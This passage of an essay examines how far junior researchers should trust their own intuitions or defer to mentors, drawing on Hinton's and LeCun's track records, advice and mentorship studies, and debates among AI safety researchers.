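| 4 | 0.6 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.5 | More than 99% |

People who score 2.5 are the most skilled on average. Hardly anyone in a quiet area can reach 5, because that would take extraordinary skill, so nearly everyone with that score reached it through snowballing luck. People who score 5 are less skilled on average than people who score 1.

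This reversal needs fairly extreme conditions. If luck in the snowballing areas had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, expected skill would keep rising with success. The reversal also disappears if you compare people only with others in the same kind of area, where the more successful person is more skilled on average. Machine learning probably does have strong snowballing, because a method that becomes popular early attracts people who improve it and build tools for it. A moderately successful researcher in a field with less snowballing could be a better judge of problems than a star of machine learning, but nobody has measured how strong the effect is among individual researchers in the two kinds of field.

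Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found in a simple model that, over repeated rounds of selection, the average skill of the survivors may rise at first and then fall. So people who reach a later stage of an academic career aren't necessarily more skilled on average than those at the stage before.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that someone who correctly predicts an extreme event, such as a surprising success, may be a poor forecaster. Suppose that five of 100 unpopular research ideas will turn out to be correct. A bold researcher backs all 100, while a careful one backs ten, including three of the five winners. If you look only at the winners, the bold researcher seems better, with five to the careful one's three. But the careful researcher was right 30 per cent of the time and the bold one only 5 per cent. To compare their judgement, you also need to count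 the ideas they backed that failed.

### Hinton's and LeCun's bets

Hinton's advice to trust your intuitions is persuasive largely because he was right about neural networks when most computer scientists thought they were hopeless. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, has a similar history. The table lists some of the bets they are known for, including ones that went badly.

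| Researcher and date | Bet | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, from the 1970s | Neural networks can learn complicated tasks from data | Right |
| Hinton, 1980s | Boltzmann machines are how the brain works | Not established |
| LeCun, from the late 1980s | Convolutional networks are a good way to recognise images | Right |
| Hinton, 2016 | Hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning will outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten | Wrong about training; the comparison with radiologists depends on the task |
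| Hinton, 2017 | Capsule networks will improve on convolutional networks | Not borne out so far |
| Hinton, for most of his career | AI more intelligent than people is a long way off | Unsettled, but Hinton has changed his mind |
| LeCun, 2024 | Students who want to build the next generation of AI should not work on large language models | Unsettled |
| Hinton, December 2024 | There is a 50 per cent chance of AI smarter than people in between 4 and 19 years | Unsettled |

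Hinton had an argument for neural networks as well as a hunch. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he explains that brains were evidence that networks of neurons could learn to do complicated things. Most AI researchers replied that the knowledge had to be innate or that a system had to learn symbolic rules. So his intuition was about how much weight to give an argument his opponents also knew. LeCun built his convolutional networks on the assumption that a pattern such as an edge can appear anywhere in an image, so they look for the same small patterns throughout it. They dominated image recognition in the 2010s and are still widely used, although they now compete with transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

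Boltzmann machines are harder to count as a success or failure of intuition. They are neural networks whose units switch on and off partly at random as they learn the patterns in their data. Hinton and Terry Sejnowski found the learning method so elegant that they were convinced the brain had to work that way. They thought they might win the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, and agreed to split it if only one of them won. Four decades later Hinton did win a Nobel Prize partly for Boltzmann machines, but in physics. The work was valuable, but the idea that had excited them most, that the brain learns this way, has never been confirmed, so the prize is not good evidence that they were right about it.

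The prediction about radiologists was more clearly wrong, at least as career advice. A doctor who ignored Hinton and began training in 2016 could have qualified around the end of his five-year period, when hospitals were still hiring. Software matches or beats radiologists at some narrow tasks, and Hinton has since said he was talking only about reading images and was wrong about the timing. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, discuss findings with other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton knew a great deal about image recognition and much less about hospitals, so fractionated expertise may explain the mistake. He had also called the five-year prediction completely obvious, which suggests he was poorly calibrated.

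Capsule networks were within Hinton's own field. They group units into "capsules" that represent an object or part of an object along with its position and angle, so that the network can check whether the parts fit together. Hinton thought convolutional networks lost too much information about position and angle. He may have been right about this weakness, but most researchers dealt with it in other ways, and capsules never became a standard tool. If most ideas that defy the consensus are wrong, as Hinton believes, a good researcher who pursues them will have several failures like this, so the failure doesn't show that trying capsules was poor judgement.

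Hinton's views on advanced AI can't be scored yet. He regrets having assumed that superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people, was so far off that he could worry about it later. In December 2024 he forecast that the chance of its having arrived would reach 50 per cent between the end of 2028 and the end of 2043. This is harder to check than it looks, because a 50 per cent forecast allows for either outcome. He got the range by subtracting a year from the time remaining in his previous year's guess, so he apparently hadn't learned anything since then that changed the expected date.

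LeCun told students that large companies controlled the work on language models, so students had little to contribute. This seems too strong, since university researchers have kept publishing useful experiments on these models. He also doesn't expect language models to reach human-level intelligence, and told students to work on systems that overcome their limits. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a student who ignored him would have learned skills that many employers want. But that doesn't settle whether a different approach will eventually replace language models. The question may never have a clear answer, because developers keep adding other methods to language models, and people may disagree about whether the result is still a language model.

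Hinton's record looks mediocre if you count every bet equally, but if you weight the bets by importance, his success with neural networks outweighs all his misses together. However, that success is also the reason anyone is examining his record. If neural networks had failed, somebody else would be giving the advice. To estimate his judgement fairly, you would have to leave out that bet and look at the others. The same problem arises with LeCun and convolutional networks.

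The others in the table are not a fair sample either, because people remember bold public statements that went wrong. Hinton also helped to develop dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them, and distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Both became standard tools. LeCun argued in 2016 that AI systems would learn mostly by prediction from unlabelled data, and language models now get most of their knowledge in roughly this way. Adding these would make both records look much better, and nobody has a list of the ideas they privately abandoned.

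Two hand-picked careers can illustrate how hard it is to judge a scientist's record, but they can't show how good successful scientists' judgement is in general. Measuring that would require dated predictions from a large group of researchers chosen before anyone knew which of them would become famous.

Hinton and LeCun also disagree about how dangerous AI is, one of the most important questions in their field. Hinton thinks nobody knows whether people can stay in control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and that anyone who is sure it will be fine is crazy. LeCun has publicly dismissed fears that AI will threaten humanity's existence. Both have the same award for work in the same field, so a student can't settle the question by siding with the more successful scientist.

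## Why good researchers can give poor advice

An adviser who is good at choosing problems may still give a student unhelpful advice on how to do it. The adviser has to know how they choose problems, put it into words and pick out the part this student needs, and something useful can be lost at each step.

### Tips from the best players

In *Tips From the Top* (2022), Levari, Gilbert and Wilson tested whether the best performers give the best advice, using a series of studies with 8,693 participants. Most participants played Word Scramble, in which players have 60 seconds to find as many words as they can in a four-by-four grid of letters.

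More than 1,100 people played three rounds and then chose whose advice they would like to read. They strongly preferred the top scorers. To find out whether this was sensible, the researchers had 100 advisers play six rounds and write advice for future players. They then randomly split another 2,085 people into two groups. Each person in one group played a round, read advice from a random adviser and played five more. People in the other group played six rounds without advice.

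According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, people playing a game did better after reading advice, but advice from the best performers helped no more on average than advice from the others. The best performers had expected their advice to be the best. People who read it also thought it had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. A similar study with darts had much the same result.

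Two assistants who didn't know the study's purpose scored the advice for seven properties that might explain why the top players' advice seemed better, including how articulate, authoritative and easy to act on it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful readers found the advice, and it had no correlation with how much the advice actually helped. The top players had written more suggestions. Hamming's lecture may seem so valuable partly because it also makes many suggestions, about Friday afternoons, office doors, courage, hard work and the dangers of reading too much.

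Outside the experiment, listeners usually know who is advising them, which probably adds to the effect. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, information about the adviser's quality was the strongest predictor of whether people took advice, and a student listening to a Nobel laureate has plenty of that information.

But playing a word game is very different from doing a doctorate. Each player read one set of written tips from a stranger and couldn't ask questions or return later with a new problem. Young points out that players might have benefited from the longer advice with more time to absorb it. The advisers were also ordinary players, so they probably differed in skill much less than a professor and a first-year student do. With only 100 advisers, the researchers could also have missed a modest link between playing well and advising well, because a correlation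 measured on 100 people is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction.

The experiment also tested only advice on how to do something. According to Young, Levari and colleagues point out that a billionaire investor who can't teach anyone to invest may still be worth listening to about which shares to buy. "Trust your intuitions" is advice on how to do research, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt that great scientists give better advice of this kind than anyone else. It gives much less reason to doubt a great scientist's advice about which of two projects a student should choose.

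### Skill without words

Levari and colleagues suggest that top performers may leave out the basics because they no longer have to think about them. Someone who has played baseball every day since childhood may never think to tell a beginner about grip and balance.

Research has many skills like this. Suppose the student shows a supervisor the odd learning curve, and she says at once that the jump looks like a change in the order of the training data. She may well be right. But if the student asks how to spot such things, she may only be able to say "look carefully at your curves", which is true but doesn't help. Like the nurses who recognised sick babies, she isn't aware of the cues she used. Researchers eventually identified the nurses' cues by questioning them, but hardly anyone questions a scientist that way before she gives a talk to beginners.

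### Mistaken reasons

Advisers who do give reasons for their advice can be wrong about what led them to it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they chose something, people work out what would plausibly lead a person to choose it, and report that. They are right when the real cause happens to be obvious and plausible.

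*Stranger than Fiction* describes their best-known experiment, in which people taking part in a supposed consumer survey chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They tended to choose the rightmost pair but didn't mention position when they explained their choice.

People can also be wrong about what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, who had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so tended to move towards the essay's position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these people gave their new opinion as the old one. A scientist who slowly came to accept an unpopular idea might likewise remember having believed it all along, and sincerely tell students that conviction from the start matters most.

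The most direct evidence about researchers comes from *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?* (Feldon, 2010). Feldon had psychology researchers of varying expertise design a simulated experiment and analyse the data, and examined their explanations of what they were doing. The explanations were largely inaccurate. Inaccurate statements were more common when the researchers did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model of the problem. Choosing a project requires the same kind of thinking. Feldon notes that people who teach and mentor others in research skills usually rely on researchers' accounts of their own work.

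However, Nisbett and Wilson were probably too pessimistic about some choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose 100 times between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as size or quality of plot. The participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues compared these answers with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was at least 0.80 in both studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw all of someone's choices estimated that person's weights less accurately, so the participants seem to have had some insight into their own minds.

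Scientists explaining why they chose a research problem have a harder task than the participants in the study by Morris and colleagues. The participants were given a list of the attributes and asked about choices they had just made, whereas a scientist recalling a decision from 30 years ago has no list of everything that influenced it. Even scientists who know why they chose a project may not know why it succeeded. For example, a scientist may correctly remember choosing a problem because it surprised her, but not realise that the project worked because a colleague had already built the software she needed.

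### Advice that fits the adviser

Experienced researchers also forget how much a beginner lacks. Suppose a professor recommends testing five ideas quickly before committing to one. She can test all five in a week because she has working code and knows which settings matter. A new student who needs three weeks for each test would spend 15 weeks, nearly all of a four-month project. Similarly, you can follow Hinton's advice to read until you notice something that everybody is doing wrong only if you can tell a mistake from a choice made for reasons you haven't learned yet.

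Many advisers give the advice they needed when they were younger. A professor who spent two years perfecting a method that nobody used may tell every student to publish early. That would have been excellent advice for him at 25, and it suits students who polish their work for too long, but it is bad advice for a student who already submits results after running an experiment once. Szegedy's complaint about listening to the mentors he respected may be accurate about his own career, but someone who has never taken a mentor's criticism seriously can't learn much from that complaint.

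Advice can also become outdated as a field grows more crowded. When Hinton began working on neural networks, few people wanted to, so a good idea could go unexplored for years. NeurIPS received about 18 times as many submissions in 2026 as in 2014. If each submission had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a particular student's idea, the chance of somebody else submitting it would have risen from 15 per cent in 2014 to 95 per cent in 2026. The real increase is probably smaller, because the field now covers many more topics. But a student who notices an obvious gap today has more reason to suspect that several groups are already working on it, or have tried and failed without publishing.

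A researcher who became known for training the best model of its day on one or two machines may tell students to aim for the best results in the field. For general-purpose language models, the computing power needed to do that now costs far more than a university group can usually afford. LeCun took this change into account when he told students to leave large language models to the companies.

LeCun's advice also shows how hard it is to separate conviction from self-interest. When he told students to look for alternatives to language models, he was working on such alternatives himself. He may well have been sincere, since people tend to work on what they believe in. But advisers also benefit when talented people join their research agenda, because they gain useful results, citations and possible recruits. In AI safety, the head of a small team may honestly believe that the team's problem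 is the most neglected in the field, partly because she constantly wishes she had more people to work on it. A student who hears this learns that she believes it, which was already clear from her choice of work.

### The same advice for different listeners

Even advice that suits most people can harm some who follow it. "Be bolder" helps a student who never tries anything risky and hurts one who already takes too many risks. Suppose it is best to spend 30 per cent of your research time on long shots. A timid student spends 10 per cent and a reckless one 50 per cent, and each adds 10 percentage points after hearing the advice. The timid student is now 10 points from the ideal instead of 20, while the reckless one is 30 points away instead of 20.

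Suppose also that the cost of being away from the ideal grows with the square of the distance. Let e be how far above the ideal a student starts (negative for someone below it), and d how far the advice moves them. The cost then changes by

(e + d)² − e² = d × (2e + d).

The advice changes the timid student's loss by 10 × (−40 + 10) = −300 and the reckless student's by 10 × (40 + 10) = +500, so it does harm overall if it reaches equal numbers of each. It also harms anyone already at the ideal, and helps only those who start below it by more than half the distance the advice moves them.

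The advice in this example does good on average only if more than 62.5 per cent of the people who follow it are timid. A speaker can't ensure this by checking that most of the audience is timid, because listeners decide which advice to follow. If 80 per cent of listeners are timid, but the reckless ones are three times as likely to act on the advice, only 57 per cent of those who follow it will be timid. The advice would then do slightly more harm than good, even though it was right for most of the audience.

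Although the numbers are invented, people probably do select advice this way. A student tired of a supervisor's objections will enjoy Gorbunov's advice not to listen to established researchers. A student afraid of starting can find plenty of people who recommend several more years of reading. Some people look for advice that corrects their weaknesses, but they can only do this if they know what their weaknesses are.

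### Students of future prizewinners

There is evidence that having a good mentor matters, which it hardly would if all advice lost this much. The best-known evidence comes from *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020), which covers 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who had published more than a million papers between 1960 and 2017.

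Good students choose good mentors, and good mentors can choose among them, so it is hard to tell how much a mentor helps. Ma and colleagues tried to get around this by forming groups of six mentors who looked alike on 11 measures, including field, publications, citations, number of students and rank of university. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. They compared that mentor's students who graduated before the prize with students of the other mentors in the group. They assumed that the future prizewinner already had an unusual ability to do celebrated research, but that students couldn't see it from the record.

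The table shows how many times as likely the future prizewinners' students were to succeed. The adjusted figures come from a regression that accounts for many other differences, such as the student's citations and university. They are odds ratios, which are close to ratios of probabilities when success is rare. I calculated the 95 per cent intervals from the published regression results.

| Student's achievement | Before adjustment | After adjustment | 95% interval after adjustment |
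|---|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 to 2.9 |
| Elected to the US National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Both of these, and in the top 25% of their field for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The result for prizes is fairly strong, while the other two are only just distinguishable from no difference. However, the regression may leave out part of a mentor's effect, because it compares students with similar citations and a good mentor may have helped them earn those citations.

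Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) gives the unadjusted figure for the last row, "almost six times", and concludes that the mentors clearly passed something on. Uzzi told Chemistry World that a researcher with such a mentor had "doubled or quadrupled" their chance of a superstar career. Both attribute the whole difference to the mentor, but a study without random assignment can't establish that. In Marginal Revolution's *The importance of mentorship* (2023), the blogger asks how much of the difference comes from what mentors add and how much from their skill at finding or attracting talent.

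Selection would have to be strong to explain by itself why future prizewinners' students win 2.1 times as many prizes. Suppose one in ten students of ordinary mentors is exceptional, and exceptional students are ten times as likely as the others to win a prize. If mentors had no effect, about one in three of the future prizewinners' students would have to be exceptional. A difference that large would be hard to miss, but Ma and colleagues found that the two groups got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, with shares in each of three ranks differing by no more than half a percentage point. In the first ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students did worse, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37, and they overtook the others only later.

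So the future prizewinners probably didn't just attract obviously stronger students. They may have attracted students more willing to work on strange problems, where the work can look bad for years and then succeed. Uzzi's explanation for the slow start is that uncontroversial work is easier to publish and the best ideas take time to mature. That explanation fits equally well whether the students learned to take on such problems from their mentors or were already inclined to.

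Prizes also depend partly on connections. *The Scientific Prize Network Predicts Who Pushes the Boundaries of Science* (Ma and Uzzi, 2018) found that academic ancestry (who trained whom) seems to play a critical role in entering the network of prizewinners, and that ties to co-authors become more important as careers advance. A mentor who becomes famous may be able to nominate former students or introduce them to people who do. Ma and colleagues got similar results for students who had graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize, long enough to build their own reputations, but a famous mentor can still help them after that time.

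Students also did better when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote a smaller share of their papers with the mentor. Ma and colleagues think mentors pass on tacit knowledge, such as how to select problems and frame questions, which is hard to put in writing. If so, some research taste can be taught, and it is useful on problems the mentor never studied. But part of the pattern may come from how the share is calculated. If a student writes four papers with a mentor and then leaves research, all of the student's papers are joint work. If the same student stays and writes 200 papers in total, those four are only 2% of them.

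### Repeated feedback on one person's work

The Word Scramble and mentor results are compatible, because a mentor does much more than write tips. A supervisor who sees a student's plots every week doesn't have to explain how she recognises a broken experiment. She can say that this one is broken, and the student can find out by the next day whether she was right. After 50 such comments, the student may start to notice the same signs, even if neither of them has ever listed those signs.

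She can also see which advice the student needs. If the student drops every idea at the first bad result, she can advise continuing for another week. If another student has spent two months defending an idea that failed its first three tests, she can advise stopping. In a lecture, she would have to give everyone the same advice.

This kind of attention takes time, and there is some evidence that students benefit when a mentor divides it among fewer people. In Ma and colleagues' regressions, students did worse when their mentors had more students. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) found in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* that students of mentors who trained few people went on to train 37 per cent more people than expected. But this measures only how many researchers the students trained, not how good their research was.

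The timing of the relationship may also matter. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical science, who had both doctoral and postdoctoral training. Their postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than their doctoral ones. Perhaps people learn more from a mentor's comments once they have some experience to relate them to. But laboratories can also read a postdoctoral applicant's papers before hiring, so successful mentors may just be better at selecting people at that stage.

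A close mentor still has self-interest, and may have more of it than other advisers, because a supervisor benefits directly when students stay on her topic. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which 62 highly productive mentors overwhelmingly said their most successful students were those whose careers were almost identical to their own. A supervisor like this could be excellent at judging whether an experiment supports a student's claim but still give poor advice about whether the student should move to a different problem.

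## Whether junior researchers should defer

When a student and a good supervisor disagree about a project, the student defers by acting on the supervisor's judgement instead of their own. In 2021, AI safety researchers argued about how much deference is good for beginners in the comments on a post by Toby Shevlane. Shevlane was finishing a doctorate in AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI, and had been a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for about two and a half years.

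### The argument over Shevlane's advice

Shevlane told people in their first couple of years of research to think like the founders of a start-up, whose products are papers and whose customers are other researchers. He guessed that 80 to 100 per cent of their project ideas are bad, although their favourite will feel great. Ideally, somebody senior would tell them what to work on, but senior people are short of time and don't want to give their best ideas to someone who might carry them out badly. So he recommended writing down at least ten ideas and asking a more senior researcher to rank the best few.

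If one in ten of your ideas is good, a list of ten has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one good idea. Suppose a senior researcher approves 60 per cent of good ideas and 20 per cent of bad ones. Her approval then raises the chance that an idea is good from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. That is a big improvement for an hour of her time, though three in four approved ideas will still be bad. The calculation also assumes that she has this much skill, and safety researchers agreed about unstarted projects barely more often than chance.

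Shevlane didn't always follow his own advice. He kept working on a paper about controlled access to AI systems after colleagues gave the idea a lukewarm response, and they became excited once they saw a draft. He thought he could rely on his own judgment a little more by then because he had more experience. Alternatively, his colleagues' first reactions may not have been very informative.

Jan Kulveit objected that young researchers vary a lot. Some have great ideas, he wrote, and should work on them without generally adjusting to most senior researchers' taste. He also thought Shevlane's formula was partly a way to get senior people's attention, while the best early work in AI safety seemed to come from curiosity, reasoning from first principles and ignoring authority.

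Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, sided with Shevlane. He guessed that more than 95 per cent of new doctoral students in AI at Berkeley, a very selective programme, have bad ideas in Shevlane's sense. When another commenter asked what the figure would be if the best researchers counted for more, Shah said it was still above 50 per cent and probably above 80. Kulveit guessed that around 20 per cent of students at ESPR, another selective programme, have generally good ideas while still at school or in their first year of university.

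These were all guesses, and nobody had measured any of this. Shevlane was estimating the share of one person's ideas that are bad, while the other two were estimating the share of people whose ideas are bad. Someone with one good idea in five would fit Shevlane's estimate, and Kulveit might still consider that person unusually promising.

Shah's explanation of why beginners' ideas are bad is more useful than the percentages. He thought that beginners often don't know about existing work, misunderstand the goal of the field or lack the intuitions that come from hands-on experience. A colleague can fix the first by sending a link, and the student doesn't have to defer about anything else. Lack of experience takes longer to fix, and Shah thought deference helps there. In *FAQ*, his advice for people entering the field, Shah (2021) tells junior researchers to generally defer to their adviser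 when choosing projects and to have more conviction as time passes. He had very rarely seen a first-year student's intuitions beat a professor's, but it happened more often with students in their fourth year or later. In the discussion, he thought it was better to defer for about three years and then trust yourself than to do either one for your whole career.

### Whether deference can spoil good taste

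Kulveit agreed that three years is long enough for most people to retrain their intuitions, which was part of what worried him. A student might arrive with a good question that no expert works on, and find that supervisors and doctoral programmes exist only for a nearby question. After three years of learning what those supervisors like, the student may no longer find the original question interesting.

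His example was quantum mechanics. He suspected that much of the foundation of quantum computing could have been laid decades earlier if physicists had not told students that the meaning of the theory was a bad doctoral topic. The students learned to enjoy difficult integrals instead. Shah thought this sounded like a just-so story but didn't know enough physics to judge it. The example is weak evidence because we don't know how many students pursued such questions anyway and got nowhere.

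But the example does expose a problem with one of Shah's arguments. He predicted that more than 80 per cent of people who had finished a doctorate in AI at Berkeley would say their first ideas were significantly worse than their later ones. They would say this whether training had improved their taste or replaced good taste with conventional taste, because they would be judging their old ideas by their new taste. Kulveit suggested asking them whether they wished they had spent more time on senior people's ideas and less on their own. This is a better question, though their answers would still depend on their retrained taste.

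### Hinton's argument with numbers

Hinton's advice to trust your intuitions came up in the same discussion. One commenter found the logic suspicious and thought Hinton's experience was subject to severe selection bias, but also worried about discouraging the next Hinton. Shah thought the advice was wrong for beginners.

You can check the logic by giving the outcomes values. The numbers here are invented.

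| | Your intuitions are good | Your intuitions are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Trust yourself | 10 | 0 |
| Defer | 4 | 3 |

Someone with good intuitions loses a lot by deferring, since a mentor will talk them out of some of their best ideas. Someone with bad intuitions does modest but useful work by deferring and achieves nothing alone. If p is the chance that your intuitions are good, trusting yourself is better when

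10p > 4p + 3(1 − p), which means p > 1/3.

Hinton claims that nothing you do matters if your intuitions are bad. If so, the 3 in the table should be a 0, and p is irrelevant. If the number is positive, you need to estimate p. Let G be what a person with good intuitions gains by trusting them, and L what a person with bad intuitions loses. Trusting yourself is better when p is above L ÷ (G + L). In the table G is 6 and L is 3, so p must be above 1/3.

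A beginner who accepts Shah's pessimism may still have reason not to defer, depending on how much good intuitions are worth. If p is 5 per cent, trusting yourself is worth 0.5 on average and deferring is worth about 3. But research has a few enormous successes, and 10 may be far too low for what a new Hinton would achieve. If good intuitions are worth 100 to someone who trusts them, the threshold for trusting yourself falls from 33 per cent to 3 per cent. With p at 5 per cent, trusting yourself is the better choice once that payoff exceeds 61. The commenter who worried about future Hintons was in effect saying that the payoff is very large, which is consistent with all of Shah's percentages.

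The argument also treats intuitions as fixed. In a hypothetical career of ten three-year periods, each with the payoffs in the table, researchers could either defer or trust themselves during the first period. Suppose deferring turns 40 per cent of bad intuitions into good ones but, as Kulveit fears, also spoils some good ones, here a quarter. Trusting themselves improves 20 per cent of bad intuitions and spoils no good ones. After the first period, intuitions stop changing and everyone trusts themselves.

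| Intuitions at the start | Trust yourself throughout | Defer for three years, then trust yourself |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 71.5 |
| Bad | 18 | 39 |
| Average, if one in five start with good intuitions | 34.4 | 45.5 |

Under these assumptions, Shah's policy is better for beginners on average, but Kulveit is right that it harms the best of them. Trusting yourself from the start is better only if your chance of having good intuitions is above 42 per cent. The difference in the first three years is only about one point, so most of the benefit of deferring comes from learning faster. If a student learned as much from their own failures as from a mentor, there would be little reason to defer. A mentor who gives instructions without explaining them may not teach the student much.

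### True beliefs and new knowledge

A student who defers about everything can end up with accurate opinions and still be unable to do research. In Shah's *FAQ*, taking the outside view means adopting the combined opinion of experts, while an inside view is one you build from your own understanding of the arguments. Shah says you need a detailed inside view for research, because research is meant to add to what people know. People usually argue about which view leads to true beliefs more often, but he thinks this is mostly irrelevant to doing good research.

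In his example, Alice is an expert in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and Bob is a newcomer who trusts her. Bob asks what is most valuable to work on, and Alice says it is probably robustness, which means making neural networks behave reliably in unusual or hostile conditions. Her answer is based on a detailed picture of how AI systems could cause harm and what might prevent it, but she gives Bob only the word "robustness". If he starts a project straight away, he will probably make networks more robust in some way that Alice didn't have in mind and that doesn't help.

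Suppose Bob concludes that impact regularisation, which penalises an AI system for causing large side effects, is more valuable than robustness. Alice is more likely to be right, but Bob's choice of project should also depend on where he can make progress. Shah gives him perhaps a 1 per cent chance of valuable progress on robustness, which he doesn't understand in the way Alice does, and a 50 per cent chance on impact regularisation. Robustness would therefore have to be more than 50 times as valuable to be the better choice. Even if Bob were certain that it was ten times as valuable, impact regularisation would have five times the expected value for him.

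The conclusion depends heavily on Bob's 1 per cent chance of success on robustness. If his chance were 10 per cent, robustness would need to be only five times as valuable, and Alice might well believe that it is. His chance would also be higher if Alice supervised him. Shah says that working on Alice's agenda with her as a mentor would probably have more direct impact than either of Bob's other options.

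Another commenter thought the example contradicted Shah's support for deferring. Shah replied that Alice had given Bob about five minutes, whereas Shevlane's advice involved hours of feedback from senior people. He would also disagree with taking a project idea from a senior person and then working on it without further feedback. A student who meets regularly with a mentor can borrow the mentor's inside view whenever a decision depends on it, but someone who gets one recommendation at a conference has to make every later decision without that view.

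How much of an inside view a researcher needs therefore depends on the job. The *FAQ* distinguishes research leads, who set directions, from research helpers, who mainly carry out projects that leads propose. A helper can do valuable work on a direction they take on trust, but a lead needs an inside view because nobody else will notice when the direction stops making sense.

Nobody builds a complete inside view. In another exchange, Shah said that he had an inside view on a particular method of forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, but had never looked into the data on progress in computer chips himself. He agreed that you can measure how detailed a view is by how far you can break a claim into smaller ones before you have to rely on somebody else. He was less sure that this is a good way to build a view, because beginners tend to break the claim up badly.

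### Deferring in a field without an established approach

Junior researchers who defer assume that somebody knows more than they do. Perhaps nobody knows enough about how to make a much more capable AI system safe to be worth following. Kulveit pointed out that AI governance, at least as Shevlane's group practised it, divides fairly neatly into problems that senior people can hand out. He doubted that handing out problems works in a field that has not settled on its basic methods or needs to replace them.

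One researcher who has worked on the hardest parts of alignment for about a decade takes this much further, advising newcomers to learn from earlier work but defer as little as possible. On this view, deferring is most dangerous on background questions, such as whether experiments on current models can reveal much about future ones. A student who takes the answer from a supervisor may spend years on projects that make sense only if that answer is right. The most important problems are also hard to explain, so they attract less funding and fewer mentors. If so, following the available supervision will steer students away from them. Critics of the lean start-up method similarly complain that relying on quick feedback leads founders to look for value only where it is easy to observe.

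This is a good argument against treating the availability of a mentor as evidence that a problem matters. It is a much weaker argument that beginners should trust their own judgment. If experts can't learn which approaches work because nobody can test them, beginners can't either, and the experts at least know which ideas have already failed.

In *AGI safety career advice*, Richard Ngo (2023) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the youth of the field. He tells people with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority. Most of the best mentors don't work on alignment, which he accepts as long as they are willing to supervise something relevant. He also tells juniors to get hands-on practice with neural networks and look for work with fast feedback. Many want to do "conceptual research", and he tells them to assume that it is useless until it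 leads to code or proofs, which they will have to produce themselves. He says that thinking mainly about high-level solutions may suit a senior researcher whose intuitions come from practical work, but that it can't be a junior's plan.

Ngo recommends deferring to others about how to do research more than about what to believe. He also tells people to look hard for the core intuitions behind a research direction, which mathematics or complicated algorithms can hide, and adds that most directions will fail. A student could follow all of this advice and still decide that their mentor's favourite approach won't work.

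Examples don't settle the argument, because researchers disagree about what counts as success. Kulveit cited a paper on mesa-optimisers (trained systems that pursue goals of their own) and several posts by John Wentworth as excellent early work that ignored Shevlane's formula. Shah replied that the paper fitted the formula rather well, because its junior authors had talked a great deal with established researchers while writing it. He didn't know whether Wentworth had been a junior researcher. Two years later, Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* listed Wentworth's work on natural abstractions among the directions that newcomers overrate, and a commenter objected that the critiques Ngo linked to had found the work's core intuitions promising. The list also included cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an approach that the well-known computer scientist Stuart Russell defends in a book.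 A newcomer who wants to defer still needs some judgement to choose between Russell and Ngo.

The field may also have changed since 2021. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah said that the bottleneck on his team at Google DeepMind had moved from working out the ideal approach to implementing obviously useful measures inside a complicated organisation. Deferring on what to build seems sensible for someone joining a team like that, since colleagues already have a list of things worth doing. But those measures may not be enough for much more capable systems, so Shah's account is weak evidence against the view that the field still lacks an approach to the hardest problems.

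### What helps the field

The best choice for one student may be bad for the field if everyone makes it. Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, illustrates this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with a dispute in eighteenth-century chemistry. Most chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, until Antoine Lavoisier's theory of oxygen replaced that view. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon one day, when an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist works on the better-supported theory, they all switch when they hear the news. Before then, nobody is developing Lavoisier's theory, even though it is almost as likely to be right.

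A small example shows the downside of deferring. Ten researchers can each work on approach A or approach B. Exactly one of the approaches works, and there is a 60 per cent chance that it is A. Each researcher on the right approach has an independent 30 per cent chance of solving the problem.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% |
| 7 | 3 | 81% |
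| 6 | 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 5 | 83% |

Each researcher has an 18 per cent chance of personally solving the problem by working on A and a 12 per cent chance by working on B. If all ten defer to an expert who correctly tells them that A is more likely to work, the field's chance of success is 25 percentage points lower than it could be. Yet each of the ten is right to defer if all they want is the best chance of solving the problem themselves.

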